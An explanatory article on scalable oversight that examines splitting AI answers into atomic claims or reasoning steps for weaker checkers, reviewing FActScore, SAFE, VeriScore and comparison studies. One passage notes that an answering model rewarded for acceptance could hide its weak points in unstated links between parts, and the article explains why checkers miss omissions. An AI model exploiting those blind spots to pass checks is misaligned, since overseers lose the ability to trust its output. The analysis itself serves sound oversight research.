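# Breaking AI answers into atomic claims or short steps so that weaker checkers can verify them

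## Breaking an answer into parts that can be checked

Decomposition means dividing an AI answer into parts and judging each part separately. It is meant to help weak checkers, which are people or models that could not reliably have produced the answer themselves or have little time to judge it. Examples include a non-expert reading a chatbot's medical advice, an expert with half a minute to spare, and a small, cheap model that screens a large model's output. The hope is that a checker who cannot judge a whole answer can still judge its parts. This is one approach to what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than they are.

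Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was and gets this reply:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891, where she studied at the Sorbonne. With her husband Pierre she discovered polonium and radium in 1898. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre and with Henri Becquerel, and in 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize in the same field.

This is a free-form answer, meaning continuous prose with no marked claims or steps. Here is the same answer as a list:

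1. Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891.
3. Marie Curie studied at the Sorbonne.
4. Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband.
5. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium in 1898.
6. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898.
7. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
8. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
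9. Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911.
10. Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in physics.

Item 10 is false because the second prize was in chemistry. In the prose, the error is in the words "the same field", at the end of a long and otherwise correct sentence, and a reader has to look back to see which field that was. In the list, the claim is a separate sentence that can be checked with one search, and the correct claims around it no longer make it seem more credible. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, gives this as the reason to split first, since an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a narrative that is otherwise well supported. Similarly, an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a multipart statement was left whole, the model tended to accept it on evidence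 for only some of it.

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. Accepting a faulty answer or part is a missed error, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Localisation means identifying which claim or step contains the error, as a checker does by objecting to item 10 in particular.

Atomic claims are short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a checker can judge true or false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an "atomic fact" in much the same way. A sentence is too large a unit to check because it can mix true and false information. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the study, sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of them mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.

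There is no clear point at which a claim becomes atomic, though. The Curie list could as easily have had six items, or eleven if, for example, her move to Paris and its date, 1891, were separate claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This can be split into one claim per state, and then further, down to "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for good claims, partly because earlier studies had not found that finer splitting consistently improves fact-checking.

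One criterion they keep is coverage, which is how much of an answer's content is included in the parts taken from it. If the list had stopped at item 9, every claim on it would have been true, and checkers could have judged them all correctly and still missed the error. They also keep decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a checker can understand it without the original text. For this reason, item 9 has "Marie Curie" in place of the answer's "she".

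### Claims and steps

Ten people with encyclopedias could each check one of the ten claims about Curie, in any order. The parts of a mathematical solution are steps in a chain of reasoning, so a checker has to judge each step given the problem and the steps before it.

Real answers often mix factual claims with reasoning. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) labels each step in about a thousand step-by-step answers from three language models by the kind of check it needs. An "attribution" step brings in a fact that needs an outside source, a "logical" step infers something from earlier steps, and some steps do both. In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The answer puts Texas at 39.53 million and California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The conclusion follows from those figures,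 so someone checking only the logic should pass it, but the Texas figure is wrong, and a checker would have to look it up to find the error.

Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check attribution and logic as separate tasks because they thought that reading a source closely and thinking critically about an argument interfere with each other. Agreement between annotators was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automatic verifiers they tested, which were models from 2024 or earlier, had particular trouble with the logical steps.

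Steps also depend on one another, while claims about Curie mostly do not. A mistake about her second prize doesn't affect whether she moved to Paris, but Jacovi and colleagues treat the correctness of a logical step as undefined if it follows an incorrect one. A checker therefore needs to see some of the earlier chain, and the designer has to choose how much. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposes showing the checker only the premises that a step requires, on the conjecture that irrelevant premises cause models to make mistakes when they check an entire chain at once. This works only if each step lists its premises correctly.

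### Where an error can lie

The false item about 1911 is an error within one part, the kind that part-by-part checking handles best. Small changes to the Curie answer produce errors that are not inside any single part.

Suppose the answer gets the chemistry prize right but states that Curie discovered polonium and radium in 1898 and *for this* shared the 1903 prize in physics. She did make the discovery and share the prize, but the 1903 award was for research on radiation, and the 1911 award recognised the discovery of the two elements. The error is in the words "for this", which link the two true claims, so a list of only those claims omits it. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a purer case, a biography of "Dick Hanley" that blends an American football figure with a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it, so it scores 100%. Order and grouping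 raise the same difficulty. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of independent true-or-false checks cannot express them. Whoever divides the answer can catch some of these errors if they notice the link and write it down as a claim of its own ("Curie received the 1903 prize for discovering polonium and radium"), which can then be marked false like any other part.

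Now suppose someone asks who won the 1903 prize, and the answer names only Marie and Pierre Curie, leaving out Becquerel, who received half the award. This error is an omission, something the reader needed that is missing from the answer or the list of parts. Coverage doesn't prevent it, because the list can capture everything the answer says and still not include Becquerel, whom the answer never mentioned.

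Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well model judges detect omissions in AI-drafted notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and asked the judges to assess both against the transcript. Counting ties as half, eight judge designs rated the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where 50% is chance. The researchers attribute this to an omission leaving no text to point at.

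Fox and colleagues detected more omissions when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This method breaks up the source as well, so it works only when there is a source to check against. It still missed most notes with omissions: the more sensitive of their two methods flagged 36.9% of them, and it also flagged 6.2% of clean notes. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point to an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task was different.

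### The arithmetic of checking part by part

Once a checker has judged each part, someone must choose a rule for combining those verdicts into a verdict on the whole answer. The strictest is the all-must-pass rule, which accepts an answer only if the checker judges every part sound. Jacovi and colleagues define a correct chain of reasoning this way. For biographies, Min and colleagues instead report the percentage of supported facts, because the strict rule would give a score of zero both to an answer with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. The strict rule is still the natural choice for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

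Take some assumed numbers. An answer has ten parts. The checker catches a faulty part 80% of the time, raises a false alarm on 3% of sound parts, and judges each part independently of the others. A sound answer survives only if all ten parts do, so the checker rejects it with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

An answer with one faulty part gets through only if the checker misses the fault and also passes the nine sound parts, so the chance of rejection is

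$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.97^{9} \approx 85\%.$$

If an answer's only fault is an omission, all ten of its parts are sound, so the checker rejects it 26% of the time, the same rate as for a sound answer. The same is true if the only fault is a false link that no part states. If a fifth of the answers in a batch have an omission and the rest are sound, the checker will reject about a quarter of the batch, and on average a fifth of the accepted answers will still have an omission.

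The number of parts matters as much as the error rates. The table keeps the 80% and 3% figures fixed and varies the number of parts, with 45 seconds in total to spend on the answer.

| Parts | Sound answer rejected | Answer with one faulty part rejected | Seconds per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 80% | 45 |
| 5 | 14% | 82% | 9 |
| 10 | 26% | 85% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 46% | 89% | 2.25 |
| 35 | 66% | 93% | 1.3 |

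(Thirty-five is realistic, since Min and colleagues counted an average of 34.7 facts in a ChatGPT biography.) Both rejection rates rise, but false alarms rise much faster, and the gap between the two columns shrinks from 77 percentage points to 27. So dividing an answer more finely without judging each part more accurately makes the verdict on the whole answer worse. A fixed time budget makes accurate judgement harder because it leaves less time for each part. The 45-second limit comes from an experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where human checkers read undivided solutions. Spread over ten parts, it would leave 4.5 seconds for each.

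Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive among many tests the familywise error rate, a term that *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains in another setting. Holding it to 5% over ten parts would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% on each. Rejecting an answer only when the checker flags two or more parts reduces false alarms on sound answers to about 3%, but catches a single faulty part only 20% of the time. Because each flag points to a specific part, a better option is for a person to recheck the flagged parts before rejecting the answer. This adds little work on sound ten-part answers, which draw 0.3 flags on average. The recheck can still miss the fault, because about 5 percentage points of the 85% chance of flagging a faulty answer come from cases where the checker passed the faulty part and flagged a sound one.

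*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) provides a measured error rate to compare with the assumed numbers. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, this implies that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The errors were small and easy to miss, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. This rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts. If one part in ten is faulty, the assumed numbers would leave 2.2% of accepted parts wrong, which is roughly in line with the measured rate. An error rate of 3.2% per claim is still not negligible, because if the errors were independent, 28% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one even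 after every claim had passed.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing several of its models, 12.7% of o3's claims are incorrect, and its responses average 7.7 correct claims. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. The chart shows a major incorrect claim in 22% of responses. Part of the difference comes from counting only major errors, and part presumably comes from errors clustering in the same responses. A checker's false alarms could cluster in the same way, in which case the 26% for a sound answer is too pessimistic.

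The length effect still appears in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than the previous model's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The new model also made more claims per response.

### Two questions for the evidence

The arithmetic does not show whether decomposition improves error detection, because that depends on how much better a checker judges ten parts than one undivided answer. A fair test gives the same checker the same time under both arrangements and measures both missed errors and false alarms. If it measured only missed errors, a checker that simply flags more answers would appear to be better. Fox and colleagues saw this effect when they changed a judge's prompt. On clinical texts that physicians had labelled,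 adding an instruction to check completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%, but the judge separated good texts from bad no better than before.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on claim decomposition as mixed, since splitting claims can improve accuracy but also introduces noise. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on sub-claims were reliable. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were noisy, splitting could have no effect or make verification worse.

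The answering model can write its answer as numbered steps, or the checker (or another model on its behalf) can extract claims from finished prose. The answering model is better placed to list what each step depends on. But it also chooses where to divide the answer, and training that rewards acceptance could favour answers whose weak points lie in unstated links between parts. Having the checker divide the answer removes that control, but a checker too weak to judge the answer may also be too weak to divide it properly, and may drop or distort a claim. The literature that *SoK* covers contains no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth.

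## Claim-by-claim fact checking of long answers

Fact-checking is the field where the checker, rather than the model that wrote the answer, most often divides it into claims. In the usual method, called decompose-then-verify, a separate system extracts claims from the finished answer and looks up evidence for each one. *FactAlign* (2024) uses such a system to train models to write more factual answers. The system follows the usual order, splitting the response into sentences, breaking the sentences into atomic facts, writing search queries, fetching evidence and judging the facts against it.

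### One biography, stage by stage

Suppose a chatbot writes this biography, in which one detail is wrong:

> Katherine Johnson was a mathematician who worked at NASA. In 1962 she checked the trajectory calculations for John Glenn's orbital flight. Her life is an inspiration to us all. Taraji P. Henson played her in *Hidden Figures*, a film that Theodore Melfi directed, and Barack Obama awarded her the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2014.

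The system splits the text into its four sentences, and a language model lists the claims in each. One of these might be "She received the medal in 2014", which is no use as a search query because it doesn't identify the woman or the medal. The next stage, decontextualisation, adds the names. Not every system includes this stage. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) quotes a claim that FActScore extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, "His notable film credits include The Game", which does not identify him.

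The system then retrieves evidence for each rewritten claim, and a model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The table shows plausible verdicts for two kinds of evidence, assuming the encyclopedia page about Johnson does not name the film's director.

| | Claim after rewriting | Johnson's encyclopedia page | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Katherine Johnson was a mathematician. | supported | supported |
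| 2 | Katherine Johnson worked at NASA. | supported | supported |
| 3 | Katherine Johnson checked the trajectory calculations for John Glenn's orbital flight. | supported | supported |
| 4 | Katherine Johnson checked those calculations for Glenn's flight in 1962. | supported | supported |
| 5 | Katherine Johnson's life is an inspiration to us all. | not supported | not supported |
| 6 | Taraji P. Henson played Katherine Johnson in *Hidden Figures*. | supported | supported |
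| 7 | Theodore Melfi directed *Hidden Figures*. | not supported | supported |
| 8 | Barack Obama awarded Katherine Johnson the Presidential Medal of Freedom. | supported | supported |
| 9 | Katherine Johnson received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2014. | not supported | not supported |

Claim 9 is the real error because the year was 2015. Claim 7 is true but isn't on the page, and claim 5 is an opinion that evidence can't settle.

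The last stage combines the verdicts into a score. The biography gets 6 out of 9 (67%) when judged against the page and 7 out of 9 (78%) when judged against the web. If the system leaves out claim 5 because nobody can verify it, the web score rises to 7 out of 8 (88%). The biography has the same single error in each case. These three methods correspond roughly to FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, the systems that most later work builds on.

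### FActScore and its human labels

Min and colleagues took their unit from research on summarisation. In the "pyramid" method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004, annotators pick out short content units from several human-written summaries. They then score a new summary by how many of these units it contains, giving more weight to units that appear in more of the human summaries. FActScore instead takes its units from the text under test and looks for them in a source, and it gives every unit the same weight.

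For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines. The score measures agreement with a source that the user has chosen to trust, which is why claim 7 can count against a biography that has the director right.

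To get human scores, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, and annotators corrected it. A second group of annotators then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. A fact could be irrelevant because it had nothing to do with the person or because it depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. Irrelevant facts count against the score. The published percentages for ChatGPT are 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% for biographies it declined to write. Excluding the declined biographies leaves 85.8%, and dividing 50.0 by 85.8 gives ChatGPT's score of 58.3%.

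The annotation cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which system wrote the text. Most of their disagreements were about debatable facts, such as whether Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor". His Wikipedia page has "inventor" in its title, but he commercialised the metal detector without inventing it.

In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on biographies of 183 people and found that 94.5% of facts were supported when the requested length was 100 words and 90.5% when it was 500. Part of the improvement over the 2023 scores comes from a more generous test, because the checker could search the web when Wikipedia had no answer.

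### An accurate score from inaccurate verdicts

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each fact, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompts a language model to label the fact true or false. Some variants add a second test that hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is given the source text. In the main result, the automatic scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

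That result uses the best variant for each of the three systems. The variant that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI's. Someone scoring a new model would not know which variant to trust, and Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well they correlate.

A checker can estimate the total accurately and still misjudge many individual facts, which is a bigger problem for a person reading the individual verdicts. The same variant that put ChatGPT's total at 58.7%, against the human 58.3%, had an F1 of only 70.5 at picking out the unsupported facts. (F1 combines the share of unsupported facts that the checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) Because the totals were so close, missed errors and false alarms must have been nearly equal in number. With that F1, this means the checker passed about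 30% of the unsupported facts, and about 30% of the facts it flagged were supported. A different variant, which used ChatGPT as the judge, was better at finding unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80.2, but it overestimated the total by 6.8 points because most of its errors were in the same direction.

### SAFE and the comparison with human annotators

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses web search instead of a single Wikipedia page. It extracts facts with almost the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites them to stand alone and drops those it rates irrelevant to the question. By default, it issues five Google queries per fact and checks the fact against the returned snippets. With this evidence, claim 7 about Melfi would pass. SAFE's overall score also includes a recall term, which rewards an answer for containing enough supported facts.

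VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE and human annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If those 100 were typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of all the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. The second assumption makes both figures too high by an unknown amount.

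The researchers called this superhuman performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, replied that the word might just mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". Song and colleagues point out that the comparison used only FActScore's biography data, and Zhao and colleagues note that the annotators of that data had to judge from preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. An annotator who marked claim 7 unsupported would have been following instructions but wrong by the standard of the whole web. This may help to explain why the annotators agreed with each other on around nine facts in ten but with SAFE on only seven in ten. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, they could confirm only 3.

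In a cleaner test by Zhao and colleagues, three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority vote served as the right answer. The researchers compared FActScore and SAFE with their own system, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts that Wikipedia does not support.

| System | Evidence | Agreement with human majority | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
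|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | five Google searches per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then one search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The lower agreement for SAFE suggests that extra searches add little. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five queries often returned duplicates, and that snippets without their context could mislead the judge. But they were testing their own system, and only on biographies. An agreement rate also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

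Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than human annotation. The saving is closer to eightfold when 49 cents is compared with the $4 that FActScore's annotators cost, though the two prices come from different years and setups.

### VeriScore and claims that nobody can verify

FActScore and SAFE are designed to check everything in a response. This mostly works for biographies, which are dense with facts, but long answers to everyday questions also contain advice, opinions and analogies. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number", which is trivial and raises an answer's score, and "I am 1000% better", which lowers it.

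VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that describe a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, for a reader to identify it. It would not extract claim 5. The extraction model processes the response one sentence at a time, but it is also given up to three sentences before and one after. It can therefore replace "she" with "Katherine Johnson" as it writes the claim, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting stage. Each claim is then used as a Google search query, and a model checks the claim against up to ten results.

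VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from short stories, which is sensible for a filter meant to keep only verifiable claims. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the comparison favoured VeriScore because the instructions told raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. The study also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of SAFE's worst claims.

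VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two categories because contradictions were so rare. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 3% contradicted. An "unsupported" label therefore usually means that the search neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. The wrong medal year and an obscure but true detail of Johnson's childhood would both get this label.

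### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *TriQua* (2026) uses it as one of two baselines for a newer method meant to keep claims small without losing their context.

Some newer tools are mainly faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, which makes it 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Here too, the scores agree more closely for whole systems (a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore) than for individual responses (0.80). According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact doesn't search for evidence on claims the model is already confident about, and it reads longer passages of documents instead of snippets.

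Other studies examine how well claims are extracted from answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. They found one that misstated the response and 13 that could not stand alone, and they found that three claims had been missed. *VeriFact* (2025) concentrated on responses where extraction often goes wrong. It had annotators complete claims that could not stand alone and add missing ones, to create a standard for judging extractors.

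In the most direct audit of VeriScore, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about one rejection in three was a false alarm. That proportion would probably be higher for a current frontier model. The answers in this study came from versions of a small 2024 model that made far more errors, so more of the rejections were correct.

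The choice of evidence also made a large difference. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. The two verdict columns for Katherine Johnson show the same effect on a smaller scale.

These tools do much worse on the reports that "deep research" agents write, which synthesise many scientific papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from such reports. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was right on 55.9% and VeriScore on 52.5%. The published figures suggest that about 60% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have beaten both. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences and VeriScore 37%. Search snippets rarely contain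 the evidence for a technical claim, and both systems tend to return "unsupported" when they find no evidence.

Huang and colleagues propose a replacement that reads the whole report for context, retrieves full documents, and uses follow-up questions to search each one. It reached 83.4% accuracy with the same underlying model and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, which is expensive for a report with hundreds of claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

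### What a reader can do with separate verdicts

The Johnson biography would still score 78% if the chatbot had got the medal year right but put her at the wrong agency. The list of verdicts shows which claims failed, so readers can decide which failures matter to them. Someone writing about the film can ignore the wrong medal year, and anyone can see that claim 5 failed only because it is an opinion.

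A separate verdict on each claim can also come with evidence that the reader can dispute. Huang and colleagues tested this with experts who held or were pursuing doctorates, asking them to judge reports on questions they had posed in their own fields. The reports contained 143 hidden test sentences with known answers, 120 of which the researchers had altered to make them false. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of these correctly. They then reviewed the cases where an AI checker's verdict differed from theirs, reading its reasons for each claim. Their accuracy rose to about 80% after the first round and, as the researchers brought in stronger checkers, to 90.9% after the third.

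The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the AI checker. In a breakdown of their decisions, the checker was right on about 73% of the planted claims, and the experts were right on about 80% after reviewing its reasons. When the checker was right and the expert had been wrong, the expert changed position four times out of five. In 13.3% of all cases, the checker was wrong and the expert kept an answer that was right; in another 2.8%, the expert gave up a right answer for the checker's wrong one. The three rounds of review together took about half as much expert time as the first unaided pass.

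The study had no group of experts who saw only an overall score, so it does not directly measure the advantage of checking claim by claim. But with only an overall score, the experts would not have known which sentences to recheck. The review also depended on disagreement between the expert and the checker, so the expert corrected none of the errors in the 11.2% of cases where both were wrong.

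## Experiments that compare checking the parts with checking the whole

In several experiments, the same checker judged the same text both whole and in parts. Nearly all used language models as checkers, and the results vary widely. In one 2026 study, splitting the text raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on one dataset, while a different way of splitting lowered it by 20 points on another.

### Stronger checkers and shorter texts

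Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested the decompose-then-verify pipeline with and without decomposition. Without it, the whole text was the search query, and the checker compared the text with the results. They used 382 short claims from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and 184 longer ChatGPT answers (from the FELM benchmark), and split them with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The checkers included AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are built to score how well evidence supports a statement, and GPT-4o-mini, a general model from 2024. AlignScore was the weakest checker and GPT-4o-mini was the strongest.

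The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Text | Checker | Undivided | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
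| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. They cite the original FELM study, in which splitting answers into claims helped ChatGPT and hurt GPT-4. But their own gains are small. Two points on 184 answers is about four answers, and AlignScore was close to guessing with or without splitting. The losses are larger, at up to 9 points.

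On the ChatGPT answers, every method of splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48 to about 68 but barely changed its balanced accuracy. Splitting therefore mostly changed how often the checker gave each verdict, and hardly improved its ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues weigh the benefit of simpler parts against the noise that splitting adds. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity $k$. For a whole text of complexity $k_o$ and parts of average complexity $k_d$, they write

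$$\text{undivided} = A(k_o)(1-e_r), \qquad \text{split} = A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r).$$

Here $e_r$ is the chance that a single search misleads the checker, $E_r$ is the same risk accumulated over the searches for all the parts, and $E_d$ is the chance that splitting introduces an error. Suppose $e_r$ is 5%, $E_r$ is 10% and $E_d$ is 5%. If a weak checker's accuracy before these errors is 60% on whole texts and 80% on parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. For a strong checker that improves only from 88% to 92% before these errors, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 84% to 79%.

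Hu and colleagues didn't measure the noise terms, so the formula illustrates the trade-off but doesn't test it. The formula also leaves out how the checker combines its verdicts on the parts.

The researchers looked at where splitting went wrong by reading cases that the checker got right before the split and wrong after it. Some of the resulting lists of claims left out a detail or a causal link. Others contained vague phrases such as "the research", repeated information, or changed the meaning. FActScore's prompt tended to split too finely, and VeriScore's tended to lose context. When the researchers had a model review its own list for these faults, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with the FActScore split rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without splitting. In that case, bad splitting seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy.

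Splitting has more room to improve results on longer texts. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them, and MiniCheck's score on the unsplit claims fell to 55.5%. Splitting now helped, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. This is weak evidence, partly because they kept each claim's original label without checking the added sentences.

Their more informative test joined sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, which GPT-4o split into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 when the text was left whole to 0.85 when it was split into nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 when left whole to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of parts was generally no larger than the number of sentences, which is a much coarser split than atomic claims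 because one sentence often contains several.

### Splitting or just a better prompt?

A model told to list every claim and compare each with a source is also, in effect, told to read carefully. If the model checking the whole is asked only whether the answer is correct, splitting could do better just because its instructions are fuller. AlignScore and MiniCheck take no such instructions, so Hu and colleagues' results with them avoid this problem. Their comparison was uneven in another way, because each part got its own search, which gave the split version more evidence.

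Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave the whole-answer judge a prompt about as detailed as the prompts for checking claims, to control for prompt detail. The prompt told the judge to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, not to be swayed by style, and not to break the answer into claims. A second prompt told the judge to split the answer into claims and compare each with a reference answer. A third told it to split the reference answer into claims and look for each one in the answer being judged. Each design used a single call to the model, so the judge could see the whole answer even while it listed claims.

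Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, ASQA's are ambiguous and a full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI's call for a list. Every question came with two candidate answers. One copied the reference word for word. The other was false for TruthfulQA, and for ASQA and QAMPARI it contained only the first half of the expected answers. The judge had to label each candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported.

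| Dataset | What the judge did | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | judged whole with rubric | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| | split the answer | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| | split the reference | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% | not run |
| ASQA | judged whole with rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| | split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
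| | split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | not run |
| QAMPARI | judged whole with rubric | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| | split the answer | 97.5% | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| | split the reference | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | not run |

On ASQA, splitting the answer lowered every judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The effect on the hard cases is larger, because half the candidates were exact copies that nearly any judge would accept. GPT-4.1 recognised 47% of the half-answers as incomplete with the rubric, but only 16% when it split the answer. In one example, the reference gives July 1923 as the start of construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and October 1928 as the start of work on its arch. The candidate gave only the 1923 date. Opus 4.6 rated it partially supported under the rubric, but fully supported after splitting it, because its one claim was true. Splitting the reference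 instead gave the judge a list that included the missing date.

The rubric mentions completeness and the main splitting prompt does not, which weakens the control. Zhang therefore tested 50 ASQA candidates with a splitting prompt that asked for completeness. Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric. The sample is small, but the wording doesn't seem to explain the gap.

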